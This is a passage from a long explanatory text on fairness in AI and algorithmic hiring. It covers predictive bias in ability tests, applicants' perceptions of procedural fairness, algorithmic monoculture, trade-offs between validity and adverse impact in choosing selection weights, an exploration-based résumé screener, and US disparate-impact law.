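With a test reliability of 0.80, an observed slope of 0.31 implies a true slope of 0.31 ÷ 0.80, or 0.39. If the gap in average ability is 0.79, overprediction is 0.39 × 0.20 × 0.79, or about 0.06 standard deviations. An employer has only the observed scores, so its predictions for minority workers would be too high by that amount. But it would be wrong to infer from this that minority workers perform worse than equally able colleagues.

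Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, used a method that avoids the flawed intercept test and corrects for errors in the data. They still found that cognitive tests generally overpredicted Black workers' job performance, in both simple and complex jobs and whether or not the slopes differed. This is good evidence that the older finding was not just a product of the statistical test, although the result depends on the accuracy of the meta-analyses that supplied the inputs.

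Average results can also hide variation between settings. Aguinis and Culpepper analysed US college admissions data covering 29,734 Black and 304,372 White students. In all 247 samples, the best-fitting equation had intercepts and slopes that both differed by race. But their method does not show whether these differences are large enough to matter, and results for college grades may differ from those for job performance. In a 2022 study, Dahlke and Sackett measured the size of prediction errors and concluded that the errors were small and mostly overpredictions.

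Overprediction may also reflect conditions at work. If minority employees get less mentoring, they may perform worse than equally able colleagues, and their test scores will seem to have been too high. An employer that responded by lowering minority applicants' scores would penalise those applicants for its own failure to support its staff.

Nearly all this research assumes that the performance measure is unbiased, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Suppose the test predicts a performance gap of 0.245 and supervisors' ratings show a gap of 0.35. The test appears to overpredict minority performance by about 0.1. But if prejudice accounts for 0.15 of the gap in ratings, the real gap is 0.20, and the test underpredicts minority performance by about 0.045. Gaps on objective measures make it less likely that prejudice explains the whole gap in ratings, but overprediction is usually small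 enough that even moderate bias in ratings could cancel or reverse it.

This evidence mostly concerns cognitive tests, so it doesn't show that a résumé screener or an AI interviewer satisfies Cleary's rule. To show that its software does, a vendor needs enough performance data for each group to detect differences that would matter.

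## Fair treatment of the individual applicant

A filter can satisfy every rule for comparing groups and still treat one applicant badly. Psychologists who study applicants' reactions have proposed requirements for treating each person fairly.

### Requirements of a fair procedure

*The Perceived Fairness of Selection Systems* (Gilliland, 1993) proposes ten rules of fair procedure and argues that applicants judge a hiring process by whether it follows them. *Antecedents and Consequences of Procedural Fairness Perceptions in Personnel Selection* (Konradt, Garbers and colleagues, 2016) sorts the rules into three groups: formal features of the process, explanation, and personal treatment. A more accurate filter follows some of these rules better but may break others.

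Questions should relate to the job. Accuracy can conflict with this, because a filter may predict well from information with no apparent relevance. Suppose an employer finds that people who apply early in the morning sell more. Adding the hour of application to the score would improve its predictions, but someone rejected for applying at night could reasonably ask what that has to do with selling. The employer can't justify using the hour by pointing to the statistical link if that link is an accident of the data. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) describes an accidental link of this kind in an image classifier, which told wolves from dogs largely by the snow in the background.

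Applicants should also have a chance to show what they can do. Gilliland's 1992 dissertation, an earlier version of the work, gives the example of a typing test, which is relevant to most secretarial jobs but covers only a fraction of the skills they need. If typing speed were the best single predictor, an employer could choose fairly accurately with a five-minute test and never learn that an applicant was excellent at organising people. More often, letting applicants show more of their skills also makes the filter more accurate, because it has more information about how they would do the job.

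Software has an advantage in consistency. Unlike the recruiters in the US interview experiment, a fixed scoring program is unaffected by the time of day, although a résumé's format may affect a language model's assessment. Accuracy can conflict with consistency. An AI interviewer that asks follow-up questions may gather more information about each applicant, but each applicant then takes a slightly different test.

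Feedback should be prompt and useful. Software can easily give prompt feedback, and speed matters to applicants. Gilliland cites a 1975 study in which more people withdrew the longer they waited for the selection process to begin. Useful feedback is harder to give, because a model that combines many small measurements from a set of games can produce a score of 0.41 for an applicant but probably can't show them what to practise. If it could, applicants would practise that, and the measurements might stop predicting performance.

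An explanation should be true as well as plausible. A language model's written reasons may leave out race or gender even when it changed the decision. A simple points system may predict job performance less well than a complex model, but it lets the employer say exactly why an applicant fell short.

Finally, applicants need a way to contest errors. A more accurate filter wrongly rejects fewer people but doesn't help those it still rejects by mistake. If it wrongly rejects 5% of 400 good applicants, that is still 20 people. One of them might be a nurse whose licence the software missed because of an unusual résumé layout. She can get the error corrected only if she learns the reason and someone has the power to change the result. Retests are another remedy, and professional guidelines recommended them where feasible as early as 1987. They may reduce accuracy somewhat if people get better at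 the test without getting better at the work.

### How applicants rate automated and human decisions

People usually rate automated decisions as somewhat less fair than human ones. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 53 studies with 24,578 participants. The correlation between using an algorithm and perceived fairness was −0.13. If half the participants judged algorithmic decisions and half judged human ones, this correlation equals a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

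Reactions to the system depended on how much the algorithm decided. For fairness, trust and similar ratings, the average correlation was −0.16 when the algorithm decided alone and −0.04, indistinguishable from zero, when it supported a person. Ratings of the employer, such as how attractive it seemed, were about equally negative in both cases.

Only three of the studies were field experiments. In most of the others, participants read about an imaginary decision, so the results may not carry over to people who need the job. Individual studies also disagree. Kaya and Bogers cite one in which online participants judged that AI decides on job applications more fairly than people do.

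Many of these experiments leave open whether people object to the procedure itself or just expect software to make more mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, varied procedure and accuracy separately. They showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. Each system had a stated error rate (the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejected) and a random mix of other features.

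| Change to the system | Increase in the chance that applicants chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
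| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

The value applicants placed on an appeal changed by less than 3 percentage points as the system's error rate rose from 10% to 30%. If they valued an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, it should have mattered more to them when the system made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues take the small change as a sign that applicants value procedure partly for its own sake.

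The researchers acknowledge other explanations. Applicants may doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes, or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the true error rate is lower than stated. The features were also free in this experiment, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. The study gives good evidence that a lower error rate doesn't remove the demand for an appeal, but weaker evidence about why.

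### Perceived fairness is not the same as fairness

The results in the table are a reason for caution about relying on applicants' preferences. Respondents liked "AI screens first" almost as much as "AI suggests", although under "AI screens first" no human needs to see the applications that the AI rejects, which for a rejected applicant is close to having the AI decide alone.

Applicants can notice a rude interviewer or an irrelevant question, but they rarely know a hiring filter's error rate or how other applicants fared. Kaya and Bogers (2025) surveyed 246 job seekers from a Danish job portal's panel for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*. About 30% reported discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work, and they most often suspected their age was the reason. Another 20% didn't know whether they had experienced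 it. The survey was meant to find people to interview, so these figures may not represent Danish job seekers generally.

A procedure can also seem fair when it has no bearing on the decision. In an experiment for Gilliland's dissertation, 260 students took one of three selection tests, and about half were then chosen at random for paid work, regardless of their scores. Students' views of how fair the process was still depended partly on how job-related the test seemed. The published account, Gilliland's *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to a Selection System*, also reports that explaining the test affected whether rejected students would recommend the employer to others.

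Appearance may also matter. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026) examines how the identity of an AI interviewer's avatar affects perceived fairness when every participant is rejected. In such a study, a friendlier or more familiar face could raise fairness ratings without helping anyone get the job.

Employers still have practical reasons to care about perceptions of fairness. Konradt and colleagues found that applicants who thought the selection process was fair were more likely to accept an offer and performed better after 18 months, though perceived fairness was unrelated to performance after 36 months. This doesn't establish that fair treatment improved their work, since stronger applicants may think better of tests that suit them. An employer that cared only about perceptions could add a human reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends, which might make applicants like the system better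 but wouldn't correct its mistakes.

### When an arbitrary rejection wrongs someone

Creel and Hellman, a philosopher and a legal scholar, argue that a manager who interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces is foolish but wrongs nobody. In their account, a decision is arbitrary if the method behind it serves the decision-maker's aims badly. One mistaken rejection doesn't prove that a decision is arbitrary, because every method makes mistakes. The evidence must show that another available method would do better overall.

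An applicant who complains of arbitrariness is therefore telling the employer to pursue its own interests more efficiently, and it is hard to see why the employer would owe the applicant that. Rejecting someone because of race does wrong them, but for a different reason, since it would be wrong even if race helped the employer predict performance.

A hiring rule is harder to justify when many employers apply it. Someone rejected by one manager for wearing black shoelaces can find work elsewhere, but not if every employer has the same rule. Being shut out of most jobs is a serious harm, so it needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even an accurate rule may not have a good enough one, since its only justification is that it serves the employers. Auditors who check group averages can miss this harm because the people a filter keeps misjudging may not belong to any group they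 measure. Using different vendors may not prevent it either, if they all train their models on similar data.

Creel and Hellman propose spreading the mistakes across more applicants. Suppose ten applicants are qualified and two models each pass nine of them. One rejects Juan and the other rejects Alice. If ten employers use the first model, all ten reject Juan. If each employer instead picks one of the two models at random for each application, Juan has an even chance of passing each time and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing all ten. The filters still miss one qualified applicant in ten on average, so the employers are no worse off.

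Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people are left without work. If the number of jobs is fixed, any extra chances one applicant gets when employers use different algorithms reduce someone else's chances. An applicant rejected by one employer can also still be hired by another using the same ranking, because once the first has hired its favourite, the next can hire the runner-up. They also doubt that passing a screen is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job.

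That is a convincing reply to the claim that shared software causes unemployment. It is less convincing about who is left out, because it matters whether the same person is rejected every time. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm would take account of new qualifications and recent work, and that a set of different algorithms could also keep rejecting the same people. This is more reassuring for some filters than for others. For example, the game results that pymetrics stored would not have reflected a new qualification.

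They also question whether fairness requires giving everyone a chance, since some applicants are better qualified than others. This objection is weak in the case of Alice and Juan, who are both qualified, but stronger when randomising would mean passing over a clearly better applicant.

Another objection is that human screeners are arbitrary too. One recruiter distrusts career gaps and another dislikes long résumés, so the result may depend on who reads the application. By Creel and Hellman's reasoning, this does less harm than a shared algorithm because the next recruiter will have different quirks. But some quirks are widespread. If most recruiters distrust career gaps, people who took time off to care for a relative will be shut out even without software, and a shared algorithm that ignored gaps would help them. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove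 when a single ranking determines the results.

*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a model of the job market in which sharing an algorithm can leave employers worse off but applicants better off on average. An average gain doesn't resolve Creel and Hellman's concern about the person whom every employer rejects.

### Who pays for an automated interview

A live interview takes the employer's time as well as the applicant's, so employers tend to reserve it for people with a reasonable chance. With automated interviews, employers no longer have that reason to limit invitations. If an employer invites 1,000 people to a 40-minute automated interview for one job, the applicants spend a total of 667 hours on it and 999 of them don't get the job. Inviting only the 50 with the strongest résumés would take 33 hours of applicants' time.

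The employer can reply that interviewing the larger number is fairer, because it lets 950 more people show what they can do instead of judging them on a résumé. Two requirements of fair treatment conflict here. The reply is strongest when résumés are poor evidence and the interview can change the decision. It is much weaker if the employer knows it will reject most of those it invites, for example because they lack a required licence.

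The burden may also affect who drops out, since women in the US experiment were less likely than men to complete recorded interviews. Hedden and Raghavan note that better-off people can generally put more time and effort into improving their prospects, although unemployed people may have more free hours. When applicants withdraw for lack of time, the filter partly selects for spare time, regardless of what its scores measure.

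Sharing results between employers would reduce the burden on applicants. Bommasani and colleagues report that over half a million people applied to more than one pymetrics position, and reusing their game results could save them from repeating the same games. Letting applicants retake the games would keep a bad result from affecting their later applications, but would favour those with time for another attempt.

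People disagree about what employers owe applicants for the time they spend applying. On a minimal view, employers owe only honesty, since nobody has to apply and everyone knows that most applicants fail. Creel and Hellman consider the somewhat stronger claim that people who spend time applying because they meet the announced criteria may be entitled to have the employer use those criteria. They are unsure, because an employer may learn from the interviews that the job requires something else.

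A more demanding view is that the employer's obligations grow with the time it asks of applicants. Before a 40-minute interview, it would have to tell them how long the interview takes and roughly how many people it has invited. Afterwards it would have to assess every completed interview and share the result. Applicants would also need some way to ask questions, which a recording doesn't allow. In a 1989 experiment that Gilliland cites, people playing applicants for high-status jobs resented computerised and written interviews more than face-to-face ones, which he attributes to the lack of two-way communication.

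Employers could also pay applicants for each completed interview. At $10 each, 1,000 interviews would cost $10,000 and 50 would cost $500, so an employer would have a reason not to invite people it had little intention of hiring. Payment might attract some people who only want the fee, and small employers might go back to résumés.

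## Choosing between filters when accuracy and selection rates conflict

Accuracy and similar selection rates conflict when groups score very differently on a method that predicts performance well. Cognitive ability tests are the standard example. They help predict performance in many jobs, but in the US there is a large gap in average scores between White and Black test takers. An employer that drops the test brings selection rates closer together but loses some information about who would do the job well.

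Most employers combine several methods, so they must also decide how much weight to give each. *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2007) shows how to find the weights that give the most accurate predictions for any given impact ratio.

### An example with two methods

Suppose an employer uses an ability test and a structured interview. In the figures De Corte and colleagues took from older research, each correlated 0.30 with task performance, and they correlated 0.24 with each other. The Black–White difference was 1.00 for the test and 0.23 for the interview.

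The employer puts both scores on the same scale, gives the test a weight of w and the interview a weight of 1 − w, and adds them up. The standard deviation of the combined score is:

s = √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2 × 0.24 × w × (1 − w))

The validity and standardised difference of the combined score are then:

validity = (0.30 × w + 0.30 × (1 − w)) ÷ s

d = (1.00 × w + 0.23 × (1 − w)) ÷ s

With equal weights, s is 0.787. Validity is therefore 0.30 ÷ 0.787 = 0.381, and d is 0.615 ÷ 0.787 = 0.78. The combination predicts better than either method alone because the two measure partly different things. The table assumes that scores follow bell curves and that a fifth of White applicants pass.

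| Weight on the ability test | Validity | d | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.300 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 0.355 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.381 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| 40% | 0.376 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 25% | 0.355 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.323 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0% | 0.300 | 0.23 | 0.71 |

A weight of 75% on the test is a bad choice whatever the employer's priorities, because a weight of 25% has the same validity and a much higher impact ratio. A combination is Pareto-optimal if no other available combination improves one goal without worsening the other. The Pareto-optimal combinations here are those with a weight of 50% or less on the test.

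On a graph of validity against the impact ratio, the Pareto-optimal combinations form a curve that falls slowly at first and then more steeply. Cutting the test's weight from 50% to 40% raises the impact ratio by 0.06 and lowers validity by only 0.005. Cutting it from 10% to zero raises the ratio by 0.11 but lowers validity by 0.023. The first cuts have little effect on validity because small changes to the weights that maximize it barely reduce it.

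### Drawing the curve with more methods

With two methods, an employer can simply list the possible weights. With four, many different sets of weights have the same validity, and some have much worse impact ratios than others. De Corte and colleagues therefore use a computer search:

1. The employer estimates each method's validity and group difference, the correlations between methods, each group's share of applicants, and the share of applicants it will hire.
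2. The program finds the weights that maximise the expected performance of the people hired. This is one end of the curve, and in the two-method example it is equal weights.
3. It finds the weights that maximise the impact ratio, which is the other end. In the example, this is the interview alone.
4. It draws a straight line between the two ends and marks evenly spaced points on it. From each point it moves outwards, trying new weights, until no weights can take it any further. The stopping points trace the curve.
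5. The employer chooses a point on the curve and uses the weights that go with it.

The employer can rule out negative weights, which would count a strength such as conscientiousness against applicants. All applicants face the same pass mark, and the employer does not adjust scores by race, a practice that US law restricts.

De Corte and colleagues applied the method to an ability test, a structured interview, a conscientiousness test and biodata. They assumed that a quarter of applicants were Black and the rest White, and that the employer hired 15% of all applicants. In their performance measure, they gave task performance three times the weight of citizenship. The table shows five of their 21 points, with average performance in standard deviations. The last column converts the impact ratios into numbers of people.

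| Weights: ability, interview, conscientiousness, biodata | Average performance of hires | Impact ratio | Black hires out of 150, if 250 of 1,000 applicants are Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28%, 34%, 12%, 26% | 0.78 | 0.30 | 14 |
| 9%, 45%, 15%, 31% | 0.74 | 0.48 | 21 |
| 0%, 54%, 35%, 12% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 27 |
| 0%, 21%, 79%, 0% | 0.47 | 0.80 | 32 |
| 0%, 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.35 | 0.87 | 34 |

Accepting a 5% drop in expected performance, from 0.78 to 0.74, raises the number of Black hires by about half. Meeting the four-fifths rule requires a 40% drop.

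Poorly chosen weights can also lower average performance. At an impact ratio of 0.48, the best weights give an average performance of 0.74 and the worst give 0.52. An employer that picks weights by trial and error could therefore lose more performance than it would by giving up some accuracy for a higher impact ratio.

The curve doesn't determine which point to choose. De Corte and colleagues note that some people would accept only a 1% loss in performance, while others would accept 5% or 10%.

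### How the revised validity estimates changed the conflict

The conflict looked severe for decades because researchers believed that the method with the largest group difference was also one of the most accurate. Sackett and colleagues weakened that belief by revising the validity estimates, dropping doubtful corrections for range restriction and adding newer data. The table lists the revised estimates and the Black–White differences (d) for the main methods. A positive d means that White people score higher on average.

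| Method | Black–White difference (d) | Revised validity |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability test | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Work sample | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Assessment centre (a set of job simulations, mostly for managers) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Years of job experience | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Situational judgement test (asking what one should do) | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Biodata | 0.33 | 0.38 |
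| Unstructured interview | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Structured interview | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Integrity test | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness test | −0.07 | 0.21 |

Some of these differences, including the one for job knowledge, come from data on current employees rather than applicants. The job knowledge gap may be larger among applicants if employers had already screened out people with little knowledge.

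Structured interviews have the highest validity and one of the smallest group differences, so an employer can often improve both by replacing unstructured interviews with them. Years of experience have almost no validity and a fairly large group difference, so an employer that ranks people by experience is probably accepting a lower impact ratio for very little accuracy.

Sackett and colleagues also calculated the most accurate weights for a combination of six methods, using the old and new figures:

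| Method | Weight with old figures | Weight with new figures |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability test | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Structured interview | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Integrity test | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Biodata | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Conscientiousness test | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| Situational judgement test | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| Validity of all six | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Validity without the ability test | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Dropping the ability test reduced validity by 0.20 on the old figures but only 0.05 on the new ones. For an employer that hires the top 10% of applicants, a loss of 0.20 lowers the average performance of hires by 0.35 standard deviations, and a loss of 0.05 lowers it by 0.09.

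The 0.05 drop in validity applies when an employer removes the ability test without replacing it. When Sackett and colleagues compared combinations with the same number of methods, those with and without an ability test had virtually the same average validity. An employer that replaces the test with another good method may therefore lose no validity. The loss from dropping the test without a replacement would be larger than 0.05 if critics are right that 0.31 is too low for ability tests, and smaller if the lower figures from this century are right.

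In *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, Berry, Lievens and colleagues similarly found that excluding ability tests generally has little or no effect on validity and substantially reduces adverse impact. Reaching an impact ratio of 0.80 still reduces validity somewhat, but by less than researchers used to think.

One reason is that if a fifth of White applicants pass, a ratio of 0.80 requires a d of about 0.15 or less, and most methods in the table exceed that. Combining methods can also enlarge the difference. For example, a structured interview with a d of 0.23 and biodata with a d of 0.33 have a combined d of 0.37 if they are weighted equally and correlate 0.16. This happens because the group differences on the two methods add up, while the unrelated part of individual variation partly cancels out.

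Ability tests still have advantages in some settings. Employers can't sensibly give a job knowledge test to people they plan to train from scratch, and structured interviews are expensive when thousands apply. Sackett and colleagues also consider ability tests the best available predictor for jobs with long and costly training, though they note that researchers had yet to recheck those estimates for the same range restriction problem.

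### Smaller gains with new applicants

Weights that look Pareto-optimal in one set of data usually do less well in another. Suppose an employer tries out several tests on 100 employees, and by chance the Black employees do unusually well on one test. The method will give that test too much weight, and some of the expected improvement in selection rates will disappear when new people apply.

Song, Wee and Newman (2017), in *Diversity shrinkage*, measured this loss in simulations. The loss was sizeable when ability tests were combined with other kinds of test, such as personality tests, and the sample had 500 people or fewer. It was usually negligible for combinations of specific ability tests, such as verbal and numerical tests, once the sample reached 100. The loss was larger when the improvement estimated from the original data was larger, so employers should be most sceptical of the most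 attractive results. Even so, with at least 100 people, Pareto-optimal weights usually did better than counting every test equally.

De Corte and colleagues used averages from many studies instead of one small sample. This reduces the influence of chance, but the averages may not apply to a particular job. To test this, they varied each validity, group difference and correlation by up to half its value in either direction. Their weights still did better than inferior weights on both goals in 61% to 70% of comparisons, and worse on both in no more than 3%. In the remaining comparisons, each set of weights was better on one goal.

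### Penalising group differences while training a model

Software that scores interviews or games may use hundreds of measurements, too many for the Pareto method to handle easily. Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, proposed building the trade-off into the training of the model. All five authors worked for HireVue, which sells automated interviews. The method chooses weights that minimise:

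prediction error + a × size of the weights + b × difference between groups' scores

The employer or vendor sets a and b. The penalty on large weights makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns. When b is zero, the method is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a model with many predictors. Raising b reduces the group difference but usually makes the predictions somewhat less accurate. Rottman and colleagues found that this method worked better than repeatedly removing troublesome predictors.

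Speer, Hickman and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Diversity-Validity Dilemma in Personnel Selection*, tested the method in simulations and in six real assessment settings. Its validity was often similar to that of ordinary regression, ridge regression and equal weights, and its risk of adverse impact was consistently lower. It was about as effective as the Pareto method overall, and more effective with fewer than about 150 people and models that scored individual questions.

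A penalty of this kind can treat some minority applicants unfairly. US law generally bars a model from using an applicant's race, but the penalty still favours features that correlate with race. Suppose a model gives extra points to graduates of colleges where most students are Black. A Black applicant from a mostly White college gets none and may lose a place to someone likely to do the job less well. In *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) warn that the minority applicants who lose out may be among the best qualified.

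Zhang and colleagues also prove that adjusting an accurate model to reduce too large a group difference must produce differential prediction, which violates Cleary's rule. Their proof assumes that the original model predicts equally well for everyone with the same test results, whatever their group. If the original filter violates Cleary's rule, reducing the group difference can bring it closer to meeting the rule.

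De Corte and colleagues put the Black–White gap in task performance at 0.21 standard deviations. In the two-method example, equal weights on the test and interview predict a gap of 0.381 × 0.78, or 0.30, which underpredicts Black workers' performance by 0.09. The interview alone predicts a gap of 0.07, which overpredicts their performance by 0.14. Giving the test just under a third of the weight predicts the gap correctly.

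Changing the training data instead of the model has had modest results. Zhang and colleagues report an attempt to remove group differences from the data by increasing the share of high-performing minority employees. The resulting model had only slightly smaller group differences and was slightly less accurate.

### Adding methods that improve the whole curve

A new method can move the whole curve outwards, so that the employer gets a higher impact ratio at the same validity. Wee, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Adverse Impact by Hiring on Vocational Interests*, looked for such improvements using averages from earlier studies. They found them in two situations:

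- The job involves helping people or orderly administrative work, and the employer favours applicants who enjoy those tasks.
- A *dislike* of practical, scientific or artistic tasks is relevant to the job, and the employer favours applicants who have it.

Relevance to the job is essential. Sackett and colleagues estimate that interests have an average validity of 0.24, but that their validity is below −0.08 in one setting in ten. Applicants can also easily claim to enjoy whatever the advertisement describes.

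### Learning about unfamiliar applicants

The methods above reweight information that an employer already has. *Hiring as Exploration* compares two résumé-screening algorithms, only one of which is also designed to gain new information. Li and colleagues used 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The firm's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only 10% of the people they chose to interview were hired.

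The standard model estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed and picked those with the highest chances. It learned from past interviews, so it had little data on the kinds of applicants the firm had rarely interviewed. If its estimates for them were too low, it would seldom pick them, and the error would be slow to show up in its data.

The exploration model added a bonus for uncertainty:

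score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The bonus was larger for applicants with unusual combinations of education, work history and other characteristics. Suppose one applicant has an estimated chance of 20% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 15% with an uncertainty of 5. With the bonus included, their scores are 23.9 and 24.8, so the model picks the second for an interview. The interview's outcome makes later estimates for similar applicants more reliable, so their bonus shrinks.

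Li and colleagues trained both models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose from applications received between January 2018 and April 2019. Each model picked as many people as the recruiters had.

| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploration model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews given to Black and Hispanic applicants | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Interviews given to women | 34% | 41% | 38% |
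| Interviewees hired (estimated for the models) | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The exploration model did better than the recruiters on both the hiring rate and representation, so the firm could have improved one without worsening the other. Li and colleagues suggest that the recruiters were choosing weaker candidates over stronger ones from the same groups.

A trade-off remains between the two models. For every 1,000 interviews, the standard model would lead to about 50 more hires, while the exploration model would select about 200 more Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews. The difference in hires may be smaller, because when Li and colleagues followed the models over time, they found no statistically significant difference in hiring rates, and the two rates were essentially identical by the end of the period.

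Li and colleagues estimated the 32% and 27% by weighting interviewees with similar records. That method is more plausible here than in many settings because recruiters saw only standardised online applications. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters were also no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters weren't spotting hidden strengths. Among people who were actually interviewed, the firm hired 17% to 20% of those whom only the standard model favoured, compared with 5% to 8% of those whom only the recruiters' pattern of choices favoured.

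The main versions of both models used race, ethnicity and gender as inputs, which could create legal problems. Without these inputs, the exploration model's share of Black and Hispanic interviewees fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and its hiring rate fell slightly. The share of Asian applicants rose from 43% to 63%. The model no longer had data showing that they belonged to the largest group, so it gave them larger bonuses for their less common work and educational backgrounds.

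Li and colleagues also tested the standard model with a quota that made its choices match the racial mix of applicants. Only about 10% of its choices would have been hired, no better than the recruiters' record. The researchers attribute this to applying the quota rigidly to each batch of 100 applicants, which forced the model to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, however many strong ones had applied. A quota over a longer period might work better.

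The exploration model does not guarantee more diverse interviews in the long run. In simulations where Black applicants' chances of being hired rose, it detected the change sooner than the standard model and selected more of them. But it eventually selected far fewer minority applicants in simulations where their chances fell. The real data showed no decline in minority representation over the 16 months.

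The study's biggest limitation is that it mainly measures whether applicants were hired, not how well they did the job. Applicants' decisions to accept an offer don't explain the results, because models trained to predict job offers produced a similar pattern. But only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. Among workers with ratings, those the models scored higher tended to have better ratings, while those the recruiters preferred tended to have worse ones. This is weak evidence, since so few people had ratings and all of them had already passed the firm's interviews.

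### Looking for a better filter without complete data

An employer can't observe how rejected applicants would have performed, which makes it hard to tell whether its current filter is Pareto-optimal. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) proposes a test that can sometimes determine this without any assumptions about those missing outcomes. The test compares filters on the error rate in each of two groups and the gap between the groups' selection rates. A better filter must be at least as good on all three measures and strictly better on at least one.

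The test considers every pattern of outcomes that the rejected applicants could have had. If the current filter isn't Pareto-optimal under any of them, the method constructs one alternative that makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap in selection rates, whichever pattern is true. If the filter is Pareto-optimal under some patterns, the data alone can't rule out that it is optimal, and the employer needs a further assumption, such as the one behind weighting by similar applicants. Liu and colleagues had not yet applied the method to real data in their October 2026 draft.

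## What the law requires of a screening method

Under US federal law, an employer whose filter has adverse impact, also called disparate impact, must show that the filter relates to the job. Even then, the employer can lose if another filter would serve it as well with less impact. If selection rates are similar across groups, the employer doesn't have to show that the filter works, so hiring by lottery would generally be lawful.

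### Disparity, justification, alternative

The order comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Duke Power required a high-school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded disproportionately many Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court ruled against the company. It read Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, as a ban on practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

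In 1989 the Court made such cases harder to win. The workers in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* had shown that a salmon cannery's unskilled jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and its other jobs mostly to White ones. The Court held that they also had to identify the practice that caused the gap, and that the employer did not bear the burden of proving its justification. Congress reversed the second holding in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and kept the first. A case now has three steps:

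1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If it succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an effective alternative with less impact.

The Act doesn't define "job-related" or set a minimum validity. It lets a court treat a whole selection process as one practice if nobody can separate its parts for analysis, which could help someone rejected by a model that combines hundreds of measurements.

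An employer can't excuse unequal results at one stage of hiring by pointing to a balanced final result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state had promoted enough Black candidates overall, but the Supreme Court still let those who had failed its written test challenge the test. An employer whose recorded interview screens out disproportionately many women could therefore still have to justify the interview, even if software scoring later offsets the difference.

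The third step gives the trade-off curve some legal force. In the earlier example of an ability test and an interview, an employer that insisted on giving the test 75% of the weight would be in a weak position, because a weight of 25% predicts just as well with less impact. Moving from 50% to 40% is a harder case, because it slightly reduces validity and the parties could argue about whether the result is "equally effective".

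### The 1978 rules on validation

The EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) to explain what evidence they would accept. The guidelines treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, in one of three ways:

| Type of validity | What the employer shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores correlate with important parts of job performance | Applicants who scored higher went on to sell more |
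| Content | The test is a representative sample of the work | A programmer writes a short program |
| Construct | The test measures a trait that matters for the job | A test of spatial ability for a job that depends on it |

Content validity alone can't support a test that rests on inferences about mental processes. That probably applies to games like the ones pymetrics used, so their vendors would need one of the other two types of validity evidence. A vendor's reputation or promotional material doesn't count as evidence. According to the guidelines, supervisors' ratings may be biased, and employers should examine any performance measure for factors that would unfairly affect one group.

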